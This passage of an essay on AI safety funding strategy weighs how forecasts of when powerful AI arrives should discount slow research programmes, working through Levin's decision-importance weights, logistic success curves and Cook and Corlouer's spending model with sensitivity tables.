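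For work on the quality of the future, Taylor and MacAskill favour focusing on timelines of ten years or more and tentatively suggest planning for 2045. They expect the chance of avoiding a takeover to be higher if AI arrives late. If that chance were 60 percent with an early arrival and 80 percent with a late one, the same improvement in the future would be worth a third more in the late case. They couldn't tell whether improving the future would be easier or harder by then, since people will understand the problem better but today's safety researchers may have less influence over whoever builds the AI.

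The three slow programmes aim mostly at takeover impact. Forethought thinks such work counts most during a period that would end about five years before a 15-year programme was ready. Emulation could also have some trajectory impact. If its backers are right that it could provide more trusted human thinkers, those thinkers could help people make good decisions after avoiding a takeover.

Byrnes's research has a different advantage. Taylor and MacAskill point out that current AI may be unusually safe because it learns about human values from human writing, and that a system trained from scratch to win strategy games would probably be harder to align. If advanced AI arrives early, it is especially likely to be of the current kind. In worlds where brain-like AI comes first, AI may therefore arrive later and be more dangerous, which would raise the leverage of research on making brain-like AI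 safe.

### Levin's four periods

In Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin proposes looking at the distribution of decision importance, the share of all consequential choices about AI that falls in each period, instead of the date when AI arrives. People have probably already made some of these choices, and they will make others after powerful AI arrives, such as how to use it once the worst dangers have passed.

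Levin mostly defers to Greenblatt, who agreed to rough figures for four periods. Levin multiplies each figure by an estimate of leverage, then divides by the total, 103.3, so that the shares add up to 100 percent again.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
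| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The period before 2029 goes from the least important to the most important. In the example, the degree takes up 2027 and 2028, and Levin assumes that its 40 percent benefit ends after 2036. A simple version of the calculation counts each year's work only towards decisions in the same period. Going straight to work is then worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree is worth 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the weighted shares, going straight to work is worth 87 and taking the degree is worth 61.

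The degree stops being worthwhile once the multiplier for the years before 2029 exceeds 1.2, far below Levin's 3. He adapted his multipliers from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving's staff, and thinks they could be completely wrong. The ninefold gap between the first and last periods is close to the median crowding ratio of 10 that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave in 2015, but this is weak confirmation, since both numbers come from the impressions of small groups with similar interests.

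The same weights show what fraction of a research result's influence remains if it is ready at the start of a given year. The last column reverses the multipliers, giving 1/3 to the years before 2029 and 3 to those after 2036. Nobody has proposed these numbers, but they show what would happen if leverage rose with time as steeply as Levin thinks it falls.

| Result ready at the start of | Chance that full automation of AI research is still ahead (Greenblatt) | Decisions still ahead, unweighted | With Levin's multipliers | With the multipliers reversed |
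|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 72% | 85% | 56% | 97% |
| 2033 | 39% | 60% | 32% | 82% |
| 2037 | 23% | 40% | 13% | 71% |

For a result due in 2033, using decision importance instead of the date of full automation raises the share it keeps from 39 to 60 percent. Levin's multipliers then cut that to 32 percent, so the two adjustments roughly cancel out. For a result due in 2037, the multipliers lower the share by more than the switch to decision importance raises it. A 15-year programme that finishes in 2041 would keep less than 13 percent with Levin's multipliers, because people will already have made some of the decisions in the last period.

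Decision importance already allows for useful work after powerful AI arrives, so a funder who uses it shouldn't also add a residual value.

Levin also distinguishes a degree from research. A degree is flexible and will still benefit its holder in many situations if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. Research aimed at a late arrival loses more value, because more people will be working on the problem by then and because today's researchers have to guess at a situation that could be quite unlike the present one.

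Ord points out that transformers and large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, so if transformative AI arrives in 2035, its core technology could be just as unfamiliar. Different companies could be leading, possibly in China, and a rise in unemployment could have changed what voters want from governments. He recommends being less excited about approaches that depend on the details of today's world.

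This uncertainty affects some of the slow programmes more than others. A map of a mouse brain will be just as accurate whichever company leads in 2041, although people may no longer need it for safety. Proof tools could check many kinds of software. Byrnes's work depends more on a particular guess about the technology.

### When a world is too safe or too dangerous to change

Whether more dangerous worlds offer more leverage, as Greenblatt believes, depends on how dangerous they are. An extra research result won't help much if either catastrophe or success is almost certain.

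The logistic success curve is a simple model of this, in which a given effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whatever the starting odds. The table shows an effort that raises the odds by a tenth.

| Chance of success without the effort | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 points |
| 95% | 95.4% | 0.4 points |

People who disagree about the danger can therefore use the same model and reach opposite conclusions about whether the effort does more good if AI arrives early or late. If someone expects a 50 percent chance of success with early AI and 95 percent with late AI, the effort does more than five times as much good if AI arrives early. If someone else expects 5 percent with early AI and 50 percent with late AI, it does about five times as much good if AI arrives late.

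*Gearing up for long timelines in a hard world* takes the more pessimistic view that humanity is probably doomed if alignment is hard and AI arrives soon, so it favors working on worlds where alignment is hard but there is plenty of time. *Success without dignity* rejects that premise. It argues that humanity's chances aren't so low that extra effort would barely change them, and that the outcome could still go many ways, which makes extra effort especially valuable now.

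Another suggestion is to plan for the worlds in which alignment succeeds. *When you plan according to your AI timelines should you put* estimates that in more than 80 percent of those worlds, people will have gained over five years, either by agreeing to hold off building AGI or by using a limited AI to help negotiate for time. Successful worlds would then have longer timelines than average. For example, suppose AI has a 70 percent chance of arriving soon, with a 20 percent chance of success, and a 30 percent chance of arriving late, with a 60 percent chance of success. Late arrivals would account for 56 percent of the successes.

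But effort doesn't necessarily make the most difference in the worlds where things go well. If worlds where AI arrives late nearly always succeeded without help, they could account for most of the successes, yet a new research result would barely improve their chances. A funder should care how much research would change the chance of success, and that change may be largest in worlds that usually fail.

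In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney weighs these arguments and several others, and leans slightly towards planning for early AI. He suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving. That's about 2033 on Ord's forecast and early 2029 on Greenblatt's. A funder who planned only for either date wouldn't pay for a 15-year programme.

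Delaney calls his rule very simplistic, and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines. He also expects people to specialise, and says staff at AI companies should think mostly about very short timelines and high-school students about longer ones, even if they agree on when AI will arrive. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* similarly warns newcomers against dropping everything for projects that pay off only if AI comes soon, since many of them don't yet have the skills to make much difference if it does.

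### Research that others can't do later

One of Delaney's arguments for planning for short timelines is that it's easier to switch from short-term work to long-term work than the other way round. If AI turns out to be far away, people will still have time to make new plans. A funder could therefore pay for quick projects now and turn to slow research once it's clear there is time for it.

Delaney recognises that this doesn't work for anything that requires serial time. Suppose a programme has two seven-year steps, and the second can't begin until the first is finished. If it starts in 2026 it will finish in 2040, and if it starts in 2033 it will finish in 2047. If AI arrives in 2045, only the programme that started early will be ready, no matter how many researchers joined the field in the meantime. If AI arrives in 2060, both will be ready, and starting early will have achieved much less.

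The claim that work has less leverage if AI arrives late, because many more people will be doing it, is weaker for research that must be done in sequence. Later researchers can replace work done today on a problem that divides easily, but they can't go back and complete the first step of a long sequence. Leverage may therefore fall with time much more slowly for slow research than Levin's multipliers suggest. How much more slowly depends on how serial the research is, which Ord was already unsure about in 2014.

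The multipliers are also for work on AI in general. If research like Byrnes's keeps its current tiny share of spending, it could still be neglected in the 2040s, even if AI safety work as a whole has grown enormously.

Ord accepts that short-term work on AI safety benefits from being neglected, and thinks this can matter more than the risk that a project will finish too late. But he thinks slow projects can have very high leverage if they grow. In 2009 he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it had done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. He also gives the example of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to establish as a field when he and Ord first met and which now has hundreds of practitioners.

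These examples are better evidence for building organisations and fields than for basic research, because an organisation with 1,000 members is already useful, while half a chain of scientific results may be useless until someone completes it. Ord also chose two successes, and many organisations founded with similar hopes have stayed small or closed.

Ord suspects that people already working on AI safety may be betting on AI arriving early, not just hedging against it. He therefore thinks they probably underrate work that takes five years or more, though he isn't sure how the whole field divides its effort. Levin isn't sure that the present division is far from what his weights would suggest, and Delaney thinks it would be interesting to measure it. Measuring it would help funders, because the first few million dollars for a neglected slow programme could do much more good than the same money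 added to a well-funded field.

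## How large is the discount when all the factors are combined?

A funder can put a programme's duration, the timing of important decisions, the leverage of each period and the value of unfinished work into one formula:

value kept = Σ importance × leverage × (chance ready + residual value × chance not ready) ÷ Σ importance × leverage

Both sums run over the periods in which people make decisions about AI. The value kept is the worth of a programme's result as a fraction of what the same result would be worth if it were ready today. The discount for lateness is one minus this fraction. The expected value is the fraction multiplied by the chance of success and the payoff.

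Residual value here covers only what unfinished work contributes to a period's decisions, such as an incomplete agenda that people hand to AI. This is narrower than its meaning for a single deadline, because the finished result's effect on later decisions is already counted in the later periods.

### The 15-year programme over four periods

Levin's figures in Multiplier give the importance of each period. Using them requires a typical date for the decisions in each period, and 2028, 2031, 2035 and 2046 are reasonable choices. The 15-year programme's lognormal curve, counting from 2026, gives the chance that it is ready by each date. For 2035, nine years in, the chance is Φ(ln(9/15)/0.6), or about 20 percent.

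The last three columns show how many percentage points each period adds to the value kept if unfinished work is worth nothing. Levin's multipliers are 3 before 2029 and 1/3 after 2036, and the last column swaps the two.

| Period | Typical date | Importance | Chance the result is ready | No multipliers | Levin's multipliers | Multipliers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 2028 | 15% | 0.04% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
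| 2029–2032 | 2031 | 25% | 3% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2033–2036 | 2035 | 20% | 20% | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| After 2036 | 2046 | 40% | 68% | 27.4 | 8.8 | 48.3 |
| Value kept | | | | 32% | 13% | 51% |

The programme loses about two thirds of its value without multipliers, seven eighths with Levin's multipliers and half with the reversed ones. The 32 percent is higher than the 18 percent that the race formula gave with Greenblatt's forecast, because he expects people to make many of the important decisions well after AI research is fully automated.

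Without multipliers, 85 percent of what survives the discount comes from the period after 2036. Levin's multipliers reduce that share only to about two thirds. The case for the programme therefore depends mostly on the period forecasters know least about.

### Which input changes the answer most?

The next table changes the assumptions one or two at a time.

| Change | No multipliers | Levin's multipliers | Multipliers reversed |
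|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 13% | 51% |
| The programme's median is 30 years | 10% | 4% | 18% |
| The programme's median is 7.5 years | 57% | 31% | 78% |
| Residual value of 0.1 | 39% | 22% | 56% |
| Median of 30 years and residual value of 0.1 | 19% | 13% | 26% |
| Log-spread of 1.0 instead of 0.6 | 34% | 18% | 49% |
| Typical date of the last period is 2041 | 25% | 11% | 38% |
| Typical date of the last period is 2060 | 41% | 16% | 67% |
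| 20 points of importance move from after 2036 to before 2029 | 18% | 6% | 39% |

The programme's duration affects the discount most. Without multipliers, shortening it from 30 years to 7.5 raises the share of value kept from 10 to 57 percent, more than a fivefold change. Replacing Levin's multipliers with the reversed ones changes that share almost fourfold. The spread of the duration hardly matters unless most of the weight is on early decisions, since only an unusually quick success could influence those.

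The residual value of 0.1 follows from Segerie's factor of ten in the discussion of *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*. It matters most for programmes that would otherwise be nearly hopeless. With Levin's multipliers, it more than triples the value of the 30-year programme, and almost three quarters of the new total comes from unfinished work. A funder of such a programme is mainly buying a better starting point for AI researchers, and should ask for clear problem statements and ways of checking answers before a finished theory.

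Greenblatt endorsed his importance figures before the November jump in forecasts. If the jump moved 20 points of importance from after 2036 to before 2029, the programme would lose almost half its value without multipliers and more than half with Levin's multipliers.

The chance that the programme works at all is probably even less certain than any of these inputs. Open Philanthropy is open to work that is more than 90 percent likely to fail, but that could mean a 10 percent chance of success or a 0.1 percent chance, a hundredfold difference. Small changes to four guesses changed djbinder's estimate for emulation by almost as much.

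Suppose a funder's estimate of the chance of success could be wrong by a factor of 10 either way, and the estimate of the value kept by a factor of 2.5. If the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 12. Removing all uncertainty about timelines and leverage would reduce that only to 10. Still, a funder can better estimate how long the research will take by looking at similar programmes, whereas the chance of success may remain a guess until somebody attempts the work.

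### Scoring a slow programme against a fast one

To decide whether to pay for the programme, a funder has to compare its value of 13 or 51 percent with that of something else the money could buy, scored with the same weights. A project with a median of two years and the same log-spread also loses some of its value, but keeps most of it.

| | 15-year programme keeps | Two-year project keeps | How much more valuable the slow result must be |
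|---|---|---|---|
| No multipliers | 32% | 91% | 2.8 times |
| Levin's multipliers | 13% | 77% | 5.7 times |
| Multipliers reversed | 51% | 98% | 1.9 times |

The last column compares the two projects before any discount, with their chances of success included. In the toy case the long shot was worth 50 units and the short project 30, a ratio of 1.7. If the long shot takes 15 years, the short project is worth more after the discount in all three cases: 27 units against 16 without multipliers, 23 against 7 with Levin's, and 29 against 26 with the reversed ones. But as Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, someone's best option is often several times better than the next. A long shot worth six times as much as the short project before the discount would still be worth more after it in all three cases.

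Applying Levin's multipliers only to the slow programme would raise the 5.7 to 6.7. Corrections for overruns also have to apply to both programmes. If both take twice as long as planned, the slow result must be about 7 times as valuable as the fast one without multipliers, and about 14 times with Levin's.

The comparison so far assumes that a finished result stays useful forever, which favours the fast project. Cook and Corlouer's guess about how quickly research on language models goes out of date implies a loss of roughly 4 to 15 percent a year. Suppose the two-year project is about today's models and loses 10 percent a year from 2028, while the slow programme produces a theory that stays useful. The project then keeps 40 percent of its value without multipliers, 49 percent with Levin's and 28 percent with the reversed ones. In the toy case, the long shot now comes out ahead without multipliers,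 16 to 12, and with the reversed ones, 26 to 8, but it still falls behind with Levin's, 7 to 15.

How long the fast result stays useful can therefore matter as much as whether the slow one arrives too late. A verified firewall may stay useful for decades, while a method for correcting one model's flattery may be useful only as long as that model is in use.

### What published models have found

Researchers have combined similar factors to answer a broader question, which is how quickly a charity should spend its money on AI safety. Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model is the most detailed. It describes the state of research at any time by a single number R, which grows with yearly spending x:

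yearly change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03 × R

Doubling the spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and 3 percent of the existing stock becomes irrelevant every year. A similar equation covers influence over AI developers, which fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years. Research and influence together determine how prepared people are. The funder then chooses the spending schedule that maximises

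∫ (chance that AGI arrives at t) × (chance that it goes well, given preparedness at t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

The last factor is a 2 percent yearly discount for other catastrophes, which makes a success in 2100 worth 21 percent as much as one in 2022.

This has nearly the same form as the combined formula, with the chance that AGI arrives in place of decision importance. Leverage comes from the S-shaped success curve, so it needs no multipliers. But the model has no maturity dates. Every dollar spent on research immediately makes people a little better prepared, so half of a 15-year programme has value in the model even if only the whole would be useful. The model can help decide how fast to spend, but not whether to back a programme that is useful only when complete.

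Cook and Corlouer tried three levels of difficulty, defined by the chance that AGI would go well if it arrived that year: 25 percent for easy, 10 for medium and 4 for hard. The table shows the best average spending from 2022 to 2030, as a yearly share of the funder's capital. Ranges appear where their article gives different figures in different places.

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
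|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

If alignment is hard, timelines make the largest difference. A funder who expects AGI by 2030 should spend quickly because the money will soon be useless, while one who expects it in 2050 can let the money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part of the success curve.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, saving for a late arrival is only occasionally the best plan for a funder who expects AGI soon. Success has to be very unlikely now but achievable within a few decades, the yearly discount has to be low, and influence has to be either unimportant or still affordable later. In their example, AGI has a median date of 2030 and would have a 0.1 percent chance of going well if it came immediately. Someone that pessimistic has the best reason to bet on slow research, which is consistent with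 the logistic curve, where some worlds are too dangerous to change.

They also varied how much past research speeds up later work. The best spending rate was higher than in the standard case both when research became easier to divide among many people and when it got stuck on a few hard problems. They hadn't expected the second result and planned to study it further.

The most serious limitation, in their view, is that the model leaves out research by other people. This omission is harmless if outsiders do very little, but if they do a great deal, the funder's own schedule barely matters. The starting sum of $4 billion also went out of date. It was based on the wealth of donors sympathetic to the cause, and more than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the article appeared. In the model, halving the money lowers the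 chance of success from 32 to 22 percent.

One reader who checked the equations found mistakes that he thought made the quantitative conclusions unreliable. For instance, the value of saving money for a last-minute effort depended on whether the model measured money in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook answered that this error didn't affect the main results, which assume no last-minute spending. When he later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year, though he warned that he had run few samples.

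*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses an earlier, simpler model and finds much lower spending rates. In this model, the date of AGI and the amount of research needed both follow lognormal distributions, and the funder decides once a decade how much to spend. The best spending rate peaks at 3 percent a year if the median date for AGI is 2050, and at 5 percent if it is only ten years away. Part of the difference from Cook and Corlouer's 35 percent arises because the funder in the simpler model also values money left over after a good outcome, whereas Cook and Corlouer count only the chance of success. An earlier draft of the simpler model left out the value of leftover money, and its best spending rates were much higher.

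Newer models address the same question for AI companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes the services that customers lose when safety research delays a finished model. In Gan's model, a company chooses when to pause development and concentrate on safety. Knowledge gained early protects more of the later development, but it has more time to go out of date. Waiting is better only if stronger AI makes the research more productive and early knowledge would have gone out of date. Even when research productivity tripled over the period, the best starting date didn't change.

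Funders still disagree about how much to give now, even with better models. In a draft that Forethought shared in 2026, Will MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029 and invest the rest until AI progress speeds up sharply. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, puts the figure at 30 to 50 percent in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. It expects charitable money to grow faster than investments in AI, which would make a dollar given later less scarce.

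### Are the numbers too soft to use?

The values in the sensitivity table range from 4 to 78 percent. Levin doubts his own multipliers, and Taylor, in Forethought's estimates of how good the future would be, calls her numbers for three of the four kinds of failure "illegible guesses". Multiplying guesses doesn't make them more accurate, and a funder who already likes a programme can find defensible inputs that favour it. The result's decimal places may also make it look more like a measurement than it is.

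A funder who refuses to calculate still has to choose. Anyone who turns down a slow programme worth 50 units for a fast project worth 30 is assuming that lateness reduces the slow programme's value by a factor at least 1.7 times as large as the fast project's. Writing the assumption down lets other people check it. In that example all three sets of weights favour the fast project, as long as its result doesn't lose value with age, so the funder needn't settle the argument about leverage. If the slow programme were four times as valuable, it would win without multipliers and lose with Levin's, so the funder would know to study leverage.

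A rough model can also catch mistakes in intuition. The simpler spending model's author calls it incorrect but useful, because people reason badly about exponential growth. The calculation confirmed the intuition that short timelines favour faster spending, so that intuition didn't come from a mathematical mistake.

Errors in the inputs may also matter less than they seem to. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a funder who expects AGI around 2027 with one who expects it around 2039. For a funder nearly certain of the wrong date, correcting the mistake improved the outcome by roughly 20 to 40 percent. Changing the probability of the earlier forecast by less than 10 percentage points made almost no difference. The post is inconsistent about which mistake is worse, and all the results rest on Cook's own guesses.

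This reassurance applies to a whole budget spread over many kinds of work, but only partly to a single slow programme. If 10 points of importance move from after 2036 to before 2029, the 15-year programme's value falls from 32 to 25 percent, a loss of more than a fifth. That loss would rarely change the decision of a funder who thinks the programme is ten times better than the alternative, but it could decide a close comparison.

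A reader of Delaney's essay suggested avoiding precise numbers by making a table of possible projects and AI arrival dates, with each cell rated high, medium or low leverage. Such a table would quickly show which projects look good whenever AI arrives, and which high-leverage projects are neglected. It would help less with long shots, because a rating of "high" can't be multiplied by a 5 percent chance of success.
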